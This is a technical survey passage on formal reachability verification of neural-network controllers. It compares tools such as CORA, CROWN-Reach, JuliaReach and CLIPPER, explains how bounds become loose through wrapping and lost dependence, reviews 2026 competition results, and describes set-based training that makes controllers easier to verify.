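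$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2},$$

which is flat and zero at $l$ and equals $u$ at $u$. On $[-1, 1]$ it is $(x+1)^2/4$, the upper of the two curves used earlier. For the example this gives a next set of $[-1.125, 0.5]$, tighter than the ordinary zonotope's but not exact. For sigmoid and tanh, the tool can fit the quadratic to ten sampled values. The sampling doesn't threaten soundness, because the tool afterwards bounds the gap over the whole interval.

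The action then depends on the same coefficients as the state, so the plant analysis can start with the two still linked. But every layer adds terms to the polynomial, and CORA limits this growth by replacing less important terms with simpler ones that have new coefficients. This loses part of the link between state and action.

ReachNN approximates the whole network with one polynomial. It evaluates the network on a grid of states and combines the values into a *Bernstein polynomial*, a weighted average in which the nearer grid points count for more. In the example, the grid points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ have the outputs 0, 1 and 1, and the polynomial is

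$$P(x) = x + 1 - \frac{(x+1)^2}{4}.$$

This happens to match what CORA's parabola gives for $N$. ReachNN bounds the error between grid points with a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input, so it needs little information about the network's internal structure and can handle networks that mix activation functions. The error interval is symmetric, so ReachNN would use $P(x) \pm 1/4$ and obtain $[-1.125, 0.625]$ here. It then links the action to the state by replacing $x$ with the state's Taylor model. Huang and colleagues found that ReachNN's precision was comparable to or better than that of Sherlock and Verisig, but that ReachNN was slower.

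Other tools differ mainly in where they use the polynomial. POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron. Sherlock fits polynomials to samples of the network's output and bounds the error, but it handles only ReLU networks. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) connected it to Taylor models of the plant. Verisig combines the network and plant into one large system, with each neuron as an extra state variable, which is possible because the sigmoid solves the differential equation $dy/dx = y(1-y)$. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the number of variables makes this system hard to analyse.

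### Which polynomial?

Most of these tools use Taylor polynomials for the plant's smooth nonlinear functions. A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at the centre of a set, so it is very accurate near that point. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that it can be very inaccurate on wide sets. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ is smooth for all real numbers but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm i\pi$, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only within distance $\pi$. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, but on $[-4, 4]$ its Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, and the error grows to about 700 at degree 32.

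*Chebyshev polynomials* spread the error over the whole interval. At degree 10 their error on $[-4, 4]$ is 0.00044. Xie and Alanwar prove that, for functions of this kind, raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial cannot extend its useful range past the nearest complex singularity, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial of high enough degree works on an interval of any width. This matters for controllers that blend two modes with a steep sigmoid. The nearest singularities of $\sigma(x/\tau)$ are at $\pm i\pi\tau$, so a sharper switch (a smaller $\tau$) reduces the range of Taylor polynomials, and the range is smallest when the set is centred on the switch. The method changes only the polynomial and keeps CORA's set representation. It computes several sound bounds on the error and uses the smallest.

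In closed loops the advantage is much smaller. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could for a pendulum, an oscillator and a system with a sigmoid gate, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for smooth neural controllers on a cart with a rotating weight. Both versions ran into other errors in the set representation. Even a small advantage can determine whether a specification is proved, though. On two systems, the Taylor version's sets blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved the specification. If the plant is polynomial, the two versions give identical results, and on ReLU layers the Chebyshev version was slightly worse.

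The comparison also makes Taylor polynomials look worse than they are in practice, because real tools can clip a sigmoid's output to its known range, though clipping discards the dependence on the state. Kochdumper and colleagues had already found that fitting to samples usually works better than a Taylor polynomial for sigmoid and tanh. Xie and Alanwar's proofs concern a discretised plant, which advances by a fixed numerical formula. Extending them to the continuous plant requires bounds on the formula's error and on the motion between steps.

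### Separate analyses joined at each reading

Using different methods for the plant and the network lets a tool take the best available verifier for the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them each time the controller reads the state. A zonotope can only enclose a term such as $e_1^2$, for instance by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_3$, where the new coefficient $e_3$ varies independently of $e_1$. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, identify this repeated loss of dependence as why simple combinations of the two methods soon become useless, and designed JuliaReach's algorithm to address it.

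CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant from Flow*. Its developers say in the report by Sasaki and colleagues that the tool joins the two symbolically, so the action remains a function of the state. They haven't yet published the details, but the form of a Taylor model suggests that this step probably loses some precision. A Taylor model has one polynomial and one interval, whereas the network has two bounding lines with different slopes. The direct conversion takes the line midway between them and an interval wide enough for the largest gap. In the example with $a = 0$, the lines meet at $x = -1$ and are 1 apart at $x = 1$, so the interval has to be $\pm 1/2$ everywhere. The next set becomes $[-1.25, 0.5]$, which is no longer exact, as it was with the two lines.

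NNV uses star sets for the network. Zhang and colleagues note that it can compute exact reachable sets for a linear plant. However, an exact analysis produces pieces that multiply from one period to the next. Kochdumper and colleagues report that tools of this kind must merge the pieces into a single convex set or box, which often adds a large over-approximation.

immrax does not compute a chain of sets in the usual way. It builds an *embedding system* with twice as many variables, one for the lower limit and one for the upper limit of each state variable. The lower limit of $x_1$ moves at the lowest rate that $x_1$ can have anywhere on the face of the box where $x_1$ equals that limit, and the upper limit follows the corresponding rule. No run can escape, because it would have to cross a face faster than the face moves. For the plant

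$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2,$$

with lower limits $a_1, a_2$ and upper limits $b_1, b_2$, the rules give

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = -a_1 + a_2, \quad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -b_1 + b_2, \quad \frac{da_2}{dt} = -a_2, \quad \frac{db_2}{dt} = -b_2.$$

A single run of this four-variable system encloses every run of the original. If the plant has a network controller, immrax uses CROWN to bound the network's actions. This works well when the network acts continuously, because the action then depends on the current state, and each face fixes one of the state's variables. With sample-and-hold, the action depends on an earlier state, which may have been anywhere in the earlier box. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but an ordinary numerical solver only approximates that solution. A second immrax algorithm propagates more general flat-sided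 sets by following a central run and linearising the system around it.

DeepNNC, the tool that Zhang and colleagues developed, avoids the junction by treating the state at time $t$ as one function $\phi$ of the starting state. It simulates the closed loop from selected starts and uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ to bound the rest. Between starts $a$ and $b$, the function cannot fall below

$$\frac{\phi(a) + \phi(b)}{2} - L\,\frac{b - a}{2}.$$

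For ten steps of the example, $L = 1$ is valid. Using only the two ends of $[-1, 1]$ as starting states gives a lower bound of about $-1.998$, and adding more starting states moves it towards the true value, $-1$. The bound is sound only if $L$ is large enough, but DeepNNC estimates $L$ during the search. The search is also nested, with one level for each variable of the starting state, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of variables.

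### Mixed-integer encodings

OVERT and OvertPoly translate the whole loop into a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can take only whole-number values. In the example, $N(x) = x + 1 - z$ with $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so $x' = (x - 1 + z)/2$. A variable $b$ that can be only 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge x, \quad z \le b, \quad z \le x + 1 - b.$$

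If $b = 0$, these constraints force $z = 0$ and $x \le 0$. If $b = 1$, they force $z = x$ and $x \ge 0$. Minimising and maximising $x'$ over $-1 \le x \le 1$ gives exactly $[-1, 0.5]$. Joining the network to the plant adds no error, because the same variable $x$ appears in the constraints of both.

A nonlinear plant needs an approximation first. OvertPoly places a grid over the states, computes a lower and an upper value for the plant's equations at each grid point, and divides the grid into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents). Interpolating the values linearly on each triangle gives two faceted surfaces with the true function between them, and the program uses integer variables to select a facet. The approximation errors come from these surfaces, and a finer grid reduces them. Computation time grows with every undecided neuron and every choice of facet at each time step,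 because each adds to the combinations the solver may have to search. Akinwande and colleagues report that the encodings do not scale to large networks, and that both tools require activation functions with an exact encoding, such as ReLU.

### The plant inside the network verifier

CLIPPER uses OvertPoly's surfaces but replaces the mixed-integer solver with the linear bounds and branch and bound that work well on networks alone. It builds on the ability of network verifiers to bound any function made up of operations they support. Li and colleagues, for example, give alpha-beta-CROWN a single graph that contains both the state and its update. Plant equations can also be broken down into such operations, but bounding a product, such as speed times the cosine of a heading, one operation at a time is slow.

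CLIPPER instead bounds the whole expression between two planes over a box of states. For the lower plane, it can choose any slope vector $s$. If $L(p)$ is the lower surface at grid point $p$, the plane is $s \cdot x + c$ with

$$c = \min_p \bigl(L(p) - s \cdot p\bigr).$$

This choice puts the plane on or below the surface at every grid point, and therefore everywhere, since the surface is linear between grid points. Any slope therefore gives a sound bound, so CLIPPER can adjust the slope by gradient steps, as alpha-CROWN does for ReLU. On a benchmark with a simple model of a car, breaking the expressions down into elementary operations gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume after 15 steps, but took seven times as long.

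When the graph includes the plant, the objective is a bound on the next state. In the example the lower end is $-1 - a/2$, so the gradient steps push $a$ towards 0, whereas they would push it towards 1 if the graph ended at the network's output. The graph can contain many time steps, with each copy of the network and plant feeding the next. Propagating bounds backward through all of them expresses the state at step $t$ as a linear function of the initial state and the disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues call this *symbolic reachability*. The planes are valid only over known boxes, so CLIPPER first makes a *concrete* pass, which encloses the states in a new box at each step and discards the dependence between steps. This takes less computation than the symbolic pass, which CLIPPER makes only if the concrete sets cannot prove the property.

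If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split the initial set, a neuron, or the set of states at an intermediate step. It uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the bound most. Each piece of an intermediate set covers only the runs that pass through it, so CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes separately for each piece. In two tests with 96 pieces, allowing intermediate splits gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

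CLIPPER returns each reachable set as a box, which fits poorly when the true set is tilted or rotating. It also models the plant in discrete time, computing the next state as the current state plus its rate of change multiplied by the step length. A proof therefore covers the states this formula produces, but not the motion between steps or the formula's error in approximating the continuous plant.

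## Why do the bounds grow, and how loose are they in practice?

A box fits badly around a tilted set, and CLIPPER incurs this misfit again at every step. This error, called *wrapping*, is one of several reasons why a computed set outgrows the true one. The lines or polynomials that enclose the network and the plant also leave a gap, the *relaxation error*, and calculations often treat two quantities as independent when they are linked in every real run. Each of these errors may be tiny in a single step, but every step starts from the set that the previous step produced, so it carries the earlier excess forward and may enlarge it.

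### Wrapping

Ramon Moore, who developed interval methods for differential equations in the 1960s, illustrated wrapping with a rotating square. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses the plant

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x,$$

which carries every point around the origin at constant speed. The initial set is a square of side 0.1 centred on $(1, 0)$. The true reachable set is always the same square, turned by some angle. A tool that can store only upright boxes has to replace the turned square with the smallest upright box around it. After a turn through the angle $\theta$, the side of that box is longer by the factor

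$$|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|,$$

which is $\sqrt2$ at 45 degrees. The next turn starts from the larger box, so eight turns of 45 degrees multiply the side by $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$. The true square is then back where it started, with side 0.1, and the computed one has side 1.6 and 256 times the area.

Shorter steps make this worse because wrapping happens at every step. Re-boxing every 22.5 degrees multiplies the side by about 72 over a full turn, and re-boxing every degree multiplies it by about 480. The limit as the steps shrink is $e^{2\pi}$, about 535. Short steps are still useful because they keep the remainder of a Taylor model small.

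Wrapping can also make the sets grow without limit when every true run settles down. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, takes a digital filter whose next value is

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + 0.047\,(u_{n-2} + u_{n-1} + u_n),$$

where each input $u$ lies between 9.95 and 10.05. In simulation the values settle near 14. In interval arithmetic, the computed range of $x_n$ is 117 wide after ten steps, about 320,000 wide after 20, and more than $10^{33}$ wide after 100. The minus sign is responsible. The width of a difference of two intervals is the sum of their widths, so the widths follow a rule with $+0.9$ where the filter has $-0.9$. The filter shrinks differences between runs by a factor of about 0.95 per step in the long run, while its interval version enlarges widths by a factor of about 2.2. The box allows $x_{n-1}$ to be at its highest while $x_{n-2}$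 is at its lowest, although no run may ever combine them in that way. Wrapping a set in a box and forgetting the dependence between its coordinates are the same mistake.

One remedy is to let the box tilt to follow the set. Rudolf Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, does this by choosing new perpendicular axes at every step. For a filter of this kind, the theoretical bound on the width then contains a penalty factor only once, whereas with fixed axes the factor multiplies the bound at every step. Lohner's method needs more computation per step, which grows with the cube of the number of state variables instead of the square. Another remedy is to enclose the set in a new box less often. If several steps taken together shrink the set even in interval arithmetic, the tool can compute them as one.

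Zonotopes avoid the problem in Moore's example because rotating them introduces no error. But in a control loop, each undecided neuron and each linearisation error adds a generator at every step, and a tool can't keep them all. It limits the number of generators per dimension, called the zonotope's *order*, and replaces the small, least important generators with a box when it reaches the limit. This brings wrapping back, but only for those generators. A high limit isn't always practical. On the cruise-control benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues had to run CORA at a lower order than its developers' script specifies, because the specified order made it crash partway through.

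A tool can also cover the set with many small boxes. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* does this for the rotating square and keeps the cover within 0.02 of the true set. The cover needs more boxes as time passes, even though the square never grows.

### How errors compound

Suppose that each step stretches the existing excess by a factor $L$ and adds a new error $\varepsilon$. After $k$ steps the total is

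$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

If $L$ is below 1, the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the horizon. If $L = 1$, the total is $k\varepsilon$ after $k$ steps, and if $L = 1.1$, it passes $1{,}100\,\varepsilon$ by step 50. $L$ describes the computation rather than the system. In the filter, $L$ is about 2.2 even though the system contracts, so a controller that draws all runs together doesn't by itself ensure that the computed sets shrink.

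In the running example, the network's action between $-1$ and $0$ is $N(x) = x + 1$, and the true map $x' = (x-1)/2$ halves the width of every interval. A tool that computes the exact range of the action, but does not track which action goes with which state, gives a wider result. If the starting interval is $[-0.01, 0]$, both it and the range of the action are 0.01 wide. Subtracting half the action as though it were independent of the state adds 0.005 to the width, so the computed interval is 0.015 wide and the true one is 0.005 wide. As long as the computed interval stays above $-1$, its width grows by half at each step while the true width halves, so after three steps it is 27 times as wide as the true one. All of the excess comes from losing the link between state and action, since the calculation has no relaxation error and, with only one state variable, no tilted set to wrap.

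The number of control steps can therefore matter more than the length of time they cover. In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, taking 500 readings. Most of the other benchmarks have between 10 and 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the methods more conservative and explains why most tools fail on the benchmark. The specification is also unusually strict. From the eighth second on, the cart's position and the pole's angle must stay within 0.001 of zero, after starting anywhere within 0.1 of it. The computed set has to shrink to a hundredth of its original width in those directions, so even a modest, steady overestimate would make verification fail. The competition results don't show which of these two explanations is right.

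In these benchmarks, relaxation error comes mainly from the plant. Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition's systems. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were undecided during the initial pass. The sets of states are small enough that nearly every ReLU stays on one side of its bend, but the products of speed and heading in the plant's equations are nonlinear on any set.

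### What splitting buys and costs

Splitting the initial set reduces the excess because the excess is smaller on a smaller set. The crude analysis of the running example uses only the range of the action. On a piece $[-1, -1+w]$ with $w$ at most 1, the action ranges over $[0, w]$, so the computed lower end of the next set is $-1 - w/2$. The true lower end is $-1$, so the excess is $w/2$. Two pieces of width 1 make the upper end exact but leave the lower end at $-1.5$, no better than without splitting. With a hundred pieces, the lower end is $-1.01$.

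Linear bounds tighten faster than ranges alone as the pieces get smaller. For smooth functions, halving the sides of a piece reduces their gap to about a quarter, so a hundredfold improvement requires dividing each side into about 10 parts, compared with 100 for ranges alone. With four uncertain starting values, that means about $10^4$ pieces instead of $10^8$.

Either way, the computation grows exponentially with the number of uncertain values. Halving every side of an $n$-dimensional box makes $2^n$ pieces, so three rounds of halving make 262,144 pieces for six uncertain values. Longer horizons require even more pieces, because splitting the initial set doesn't change the rate at which excess grows afterwards. In the example above, where each step widens a piece by half, keeping the same excess for one more step takes about one and a half times as many pieces. If six dimensions grew this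 way, it would take about eleven times as many.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition provides the widest comparison of complete closed-loop tools. In 2026 the developers of CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach ran their tools on 12 benchmarks, including pendulums, vehicles, aircraft and a spacecraft. All four tools ran on the same 64-core server. The organisers list no graphics processor for it, although CROWN-Reach can use one. They choose not to rank the tools. The developers tune their settings for each benchmark, and some choose by hand how to split the initial set, so the results show what experts can achieve with their own software.

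Several benchmarks have more than one controller or specification, so the results are counted by instance. CORA verified 14 (one with a reduced initial set) of the 23 instances its developers report, and falsified 7. CROWN-Reach verified 14 of 22 and falsified 7. JuliaReach reached a verdict on 15 of 17, and immrax, which models the controller as acting continuously, has results for six. The CORA and CROWN-Reach totals are less impressive than they look because eight of their instances are variants of one aircraft-advisory benchmark. Each variant took less than half a second, and these verdicts assume a fixed rule for how the pilot responds.

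Differences between tools appear on the harder benchmarks. The table gives the results Sasaki and colleagues report for five of them, with the number of pieces where the developers state it.

| Benchmark (uncertain starting values) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller (4) | verified, 9 s | verified, 12 pieces, 3 s | verified, 240 pieces, 66 s |
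| Double pendulum, less robust controller (4) | unknown, 6 s | verified, 225 pieces, 67 s | verified, 72 pieces, 825 s |
| Quadrotor (6) | verified, 33 s | verified, 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | verified only with ranges 1/100 as wide, 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown, 95 s | no result | verified only with half the range of speeds, 7 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | verified only with ranges 40% as wide, 227 s | unknown, 6 s | no result |

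(CROWN-Reach's entry for cart-pole is an instance that its developers call "balancing", presumably the same benchmark.)

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller must bring it to a given altitude. Six of the variables start anywhere between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. CROWN-Reach divided each of the three position ranges into eight and one velocity range into two, and left the other two whole. This gave 1,024 pieces, whereas dividing all six ranges into eight would have given 262,144. CROWN-Reach still took a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach proved the property only for starting values between $-0.004$ and $0.004$. Covering the full initial set with pieces of that size would take $100^6 = 10^{12}$ pieces. At ten seconds each, a single computer would need about 300,000 years. Larger pieces might be enough for much of the set, but simple subdivision cannot make up for bounds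 this loose.

No tool gives the tightest bounds on every problem. CORA did best on the quadrotor and worst on the double pendulum. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach needed fewer pieces than CROWN-Reach but took about 11 seconds per piece, compared with 0.3 seconds for CROWN-Reach. On the cart with the rotating weight, JuliaReach needed 20 times as many pieces as CROWN-Reach, and its developers say that the approximation error for the ReLU controller is hard to keep small.

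A set can also be too large because it covers a whole time interval when only one instant matters. In the unicycle benchmark, the car reaches its goal only at the 10-second mark, when the run ends. JuliaReach's enclosure of the final time interval also includes states from just before then, so the tool's developers evaluated the Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds to get a tighter set.

Spacecraft docking defeated everyone. The craft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches the target:

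$$\text{speed} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}.$$

The plant's equations are linear, and the nonlinear specification, which Sasaki and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because a set that explodes, as CORA's did, would also fail a simple specification. The initial set also leaves very little margin. At its worst corner the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2 per cent at the start already exceeds the limit. JuliaReach's successful proof halved the speeds, which makes the starting speed at most 0.198.

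Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results comparable to those of the year before, with slightly shorter times for CORA and NNV. The 2026 round, in which NNV did not take part, reused the 12 benchmarks and the hardware, and the verdicts were essentially the same again. The main change was in speed. After JuliaReach's developers reorganised their Taylor-model software, the tool's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the cart with the rotating weight, but this did not settle any open benchmark.

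### CLIPPER's comparison in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, which did not take part in the 2025 competition, and five other tools on 12 instances from that competition. By their count, CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8, immrax 7, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify (the tool built on OVERT) and CROWN-Reach 4 each. CLIPPER solved every instance that any of the other tools solved.

Four of the 12 specifications are false in the version tested, and a tool counts as having "solved" one of these if it computes a reachable set at all. Of the eight that the paper treats as true, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five and immrax three. CLIPPER's extra proof over CORA was for the attitude control of a rotating body. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

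These results cannot be compared with the competition's, because every tool had to analyze CLIPPER's discrete-time version of the plant, which advances by *Euler's method*. This changes the behaviour considerably when steps are long. In the benchmark with the rotating weight, a cart on a spring swings with constant amplitude if nothing disturbs it, but an Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies that amplitude by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. With half-second steps, the amplitude triples over ten steps, which is probably why sampled runs miss the goal in two instances that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified in continuous time. The single pendulum also satisfies its specification in continuous time but violates it in the Euler version.

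One entry in the comparison appears to be wrong. It is for another instance of the same cart, with one-second steps and a position that must stay between $-2$ and $2$. From position $0.65$ and speed $-0.65$, the formula gives the positions $0$, about $-1.33$ and about $-2.65$. From every permitted start, the cart is below $-2$ at the third step, before the network's first action can affect its position. Yet the paper lists five tools, including CLIPPER and CORA, as having certified this instance. Either the experiments used a shorter step than the paper states or the certifications are mistaken. Without this instance, CLIPPER and CORA each have one fewer proof.

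Akinwande and colleagues also modified CROWN-Reach. It has no discrete mode, so they replaced its integration of the plant with the Euler formula and switched off its search for violations. They took settings from each tool's own competition scripts where they could, and reran CORA after finding that a single default setting had inflated its volumes. They were careful, but they are also CLIPPER's developers. Their workstation had a graphics processor, which CLIPPER relies on, so their times are not comparable with the competition's.

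### Measuring looseness without the true set

Researchers normally have to estimate conservatism without knowing the true set. Akinwande and colleagues compare tools by the volume of the computed set at the final time. CORA had the smallest volume on six instances, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CORA was usually tighter when it finished, but it finished less often than CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's disadvantage on the unicycle to wrapping, because the set rotates as the car turns.

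Volume ranks tools on the same system, but differences in volume are easy to misread. Doubling every side of a set multiplies its volume by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. CLIPPER's intermediate splits make the set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume, but shorten each side by only 8 or 9 per cent on average. A set that is very thin in one direction can also have a small volume even if it is far too long in another, where it may touch the failure set.

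Like an under-approximation, simulated runs put an upper limit on the excess, apart from numerical error in the simulation. The true excess may be smaller because the samples may have missed the extreme runs, which becomes more likely with more dimensions. In the airplane benchmark, JuliaReach found its violation by starting with all six uncertain values at their maximum. A random start has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the top tenth of all six ranges. So the gap between simulations and bounds, which most papers show as a plot, tends to exaggerate how conservative the bounds are.

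Occasionally part of the exact answer is known in advance, so looseness can be measured without simulation. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) report on the same year's competition for nonlinear plants without networks, which included a chemical reaction among three substances whose concentrations always add up to exactly 1. The reaction starts from a single known state, so any width in the computed sum is excess. The organisers asked for a width below $10^{-5}$ at 40 seconds into the reaction, for three versions of it. Ariadne, CORA and DynIbex got just under the target, taking between 2 minutes and 1 hour 47 minutes. JuliaReach got widths of at most $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ in less than 4 minutes. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 0.2 seconds to prove symbolically that the sum is constant, which gives a width of zero. The test measures looseness in only one direction, so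 the sets could still be too large in others.

Another measure is the largest initial set for which a tool can still prove the property. Geretti and colleagues note that reachability methods are usually very sensitive to the size of the initial set, and in the competition it sometimes had to shrink drastically. Cutting each of the cart-pole's four ranges to 40 per cent leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume, and JuliaReach's quadrotor proof covers one part in $10^{12}$. This measure is the closest to what an engineer wants to know, which is the set of states from which the system is provably safe. The reported sizes are only lower limits, because the developers report a reduced set that worked, not how much larger it could have been. The sizes also depend on how much room the specification leaves, as docking shows, and on the controller: in the navigation benchmark, CORA needed 412 seconds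 and repeated splitting for one network, but 2 seconds for another trained on the same task by a different method.

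## Can a controller be trained so that its bounds stay tight?

The two navigation networks are the same size, and what separates them is how their developers trained them.

Two networks can even choose the same action in every state and still get very different bounds. Take the running example and add two neurons whose outputs cancel:

$$N_K(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + K\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - K\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

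No simulation can distinguish $N_K$ from $N$, because the last two terms always sum to zero. But a zonotope gives each undecided neuron its own error coefficient, so on $[-1, 1]$ the errors do not cancel:

$$N_K = \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac14 e_2 + \tfrac{K}{4}(e_3 - e_4).$$

With $K = 10$, the computed range is $[-5, 6.5]$. The zonotope range for $N$ is $[0, 1.5]$, and the true range of both networks is $[0, 1]$.

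The excess comes from undecided neurons combined with large weights. If an undecided neuron's input ranges over $[-r, r]$, the two parallel lines around ReLU are $r/2$ apart, so larger incoming weights widen the gap and larger outgoing weights multiply it. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but ordinary training evaluates outputs only at individual points, and unless it also penalises large weights, nothing in the loss discourages large contributions that nearly cancel.

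Steep slopes are a different problem, because they enlarge the true set of actions too. If the action changes by 10 per unit of state, states spread over 0.1 produce actions spread over 1, and no sound tool can compute a smaller range. But the Lipschitz constant, an overall measure of steepness, can be misleading. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) compared four ways of training networks to recognise handwritten digits. The method with the smallest Lipschitz constant, about $10^8$, gave the largest computed output sets, with an average size of 276. The other three had constants between $10^{12}$ and $10^{18}$ but average sizes between 1.9 and 5.3. Constants this large are presumably very loose upper limits, so they are a poor guide to the slopes near actual digits.

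### Training on sets instead of points

Ordinary training feeds a network one input at a time, measures the error of its output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training searches near each input for one that causes a large error and trains on that. The network may still fail against a different search method, and its bounds may still be loose. The set-based training that Koller and colleagues propose uses the whole neighbourhood:

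1. Write a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training input as a zonotope.
2. Propagate it through the network to get an output zonotope with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$.
3. Compute the loss
$$(1-\tau)\,L(t, c) + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{\lVert G\rVert}{n},$$
where $L$ is the usual error for the target $t$, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $\lVert G\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $G$.
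4. Differentiate this loss with respect to every weight and take a gradient step.

The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, balances accuracy against small sets. $\lVert G\rVert$ replaces the zonotope's volume, which is slow to compute. The gradient of $\lVert G\rVert$ with respect to each generator points along that generator, so a descent step shortens all of them and pulls every output towards the centre.

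The bound can be differentiated with respect to the weights because each part of it is a formula in them. The lines that enclose an activation function depend on the range of its input, which depends on the weights of earlier layers. The gradient therefore includes each weight's effect on the relaxation error, so a training step can shift a neuron's input range away from the bend in its activation function.

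Suppose the two copies of $K$ in $N_K$ are separate weights, $K_1$ and $K_2$. The network's output and the centre $c$ depend only on $K_1 - K_2$, so reducing both weights by the same amount leaves the accuracy term unchanged. But $\lVert G\rVert^2$ contains $(K_1^2 + K_2^2)/16$, so the size penalty drives both towards zero.

Koller and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using a single zonotope pass without splitting as the verifier. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.1, an adversarially trained network classified 99.4 per cent of the images correctly, but the verifier proved none of them robust. This was due more to loose bounds than to fragility, since simulated attacks on the network failed on 98.4 per cent of the images. The set-trained network classified 98.8 per cent correctly, and the verifier proved 95.9 per cent robust.

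The size penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test with $\tau = 0$, which removes the penalty, the check still proved 89.4 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent at $\tau = 0.1$. This is probably because the accuracy term uses the centre of the computed set rather than the network's output at the original input. In the running example, the centre is $3/4$, but $N(0) = 1$. Relaxation errors shift the centre, so they affect the accuracy term even without the penalty.

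### Extending the method to reinforcement learning

A controller often has no list of correct actions to learn from. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adapts a version of reinforcement learning in which one network, the *actor*, chooses actions and another, the *critic*, estimates the total future reward. Training adjusts the actor to increase the critic's estimate.

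The set-based version surrounds each state with a box of radius $\varepsilon$, which represents the readings a noisy sensor might give. The actor turns the box into a zonotope of actions, and the plant receives the action at its centre $c$. In the simpler of two variants, the actor's weights change so as to increase

$$Q(s, c) - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_i \ln w_i,$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate for the state $s$, $w_i$ is the width of the range of the $i$-th action, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the paper's values, $\eta = \varepsilon = 0.1$, halving one of the widths is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 units of predicted reward, however narrow the range already is. The second variant also propagates the sets through the critic and penalises the range of predicted rewards. This allows an action to vary where the variation hardly affects the reward.

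Wendl and colleagues compare controllers by using CORA to compute a lower bound on each controller's total reward under any allowed sensor error. CORA could verify set-trained controllers for perturbations up to nine times as large as it could for controllers trained by the other methods. Adversarially trained controllers did well under the attacks they had trained against, but their lower bounds were no better than those of ordinarily trained controllers. A low bound can mean that a controller performs badly or only that its computed sets are loose.

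The simpler variant took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method on three small tasks, and 7.7 times as long on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. No existing tool can compute reachable sets for that robot, so the evidence of improvement there comes from simulated attacks and random noise.

### The navigation benchmark

The competition's navigation benchmark tests the effect of training on verification directly. A robot starts at rest in a square of side 0.2 centred on $(3, 3)$. After six seconds it must be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate, and on the way it must avoid a square obstacle with corners at $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, which lies directly between start and goal. The network sets the turning rate and acceleration every 0.2 seconds. One controller comes from standard reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training, and both have two hidden layers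 of 64 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 411.6 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 640 pieces, 134.9 s | verified, 25 pieces, 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous control) | no result | verified, 225 pieces, 32.6 s |

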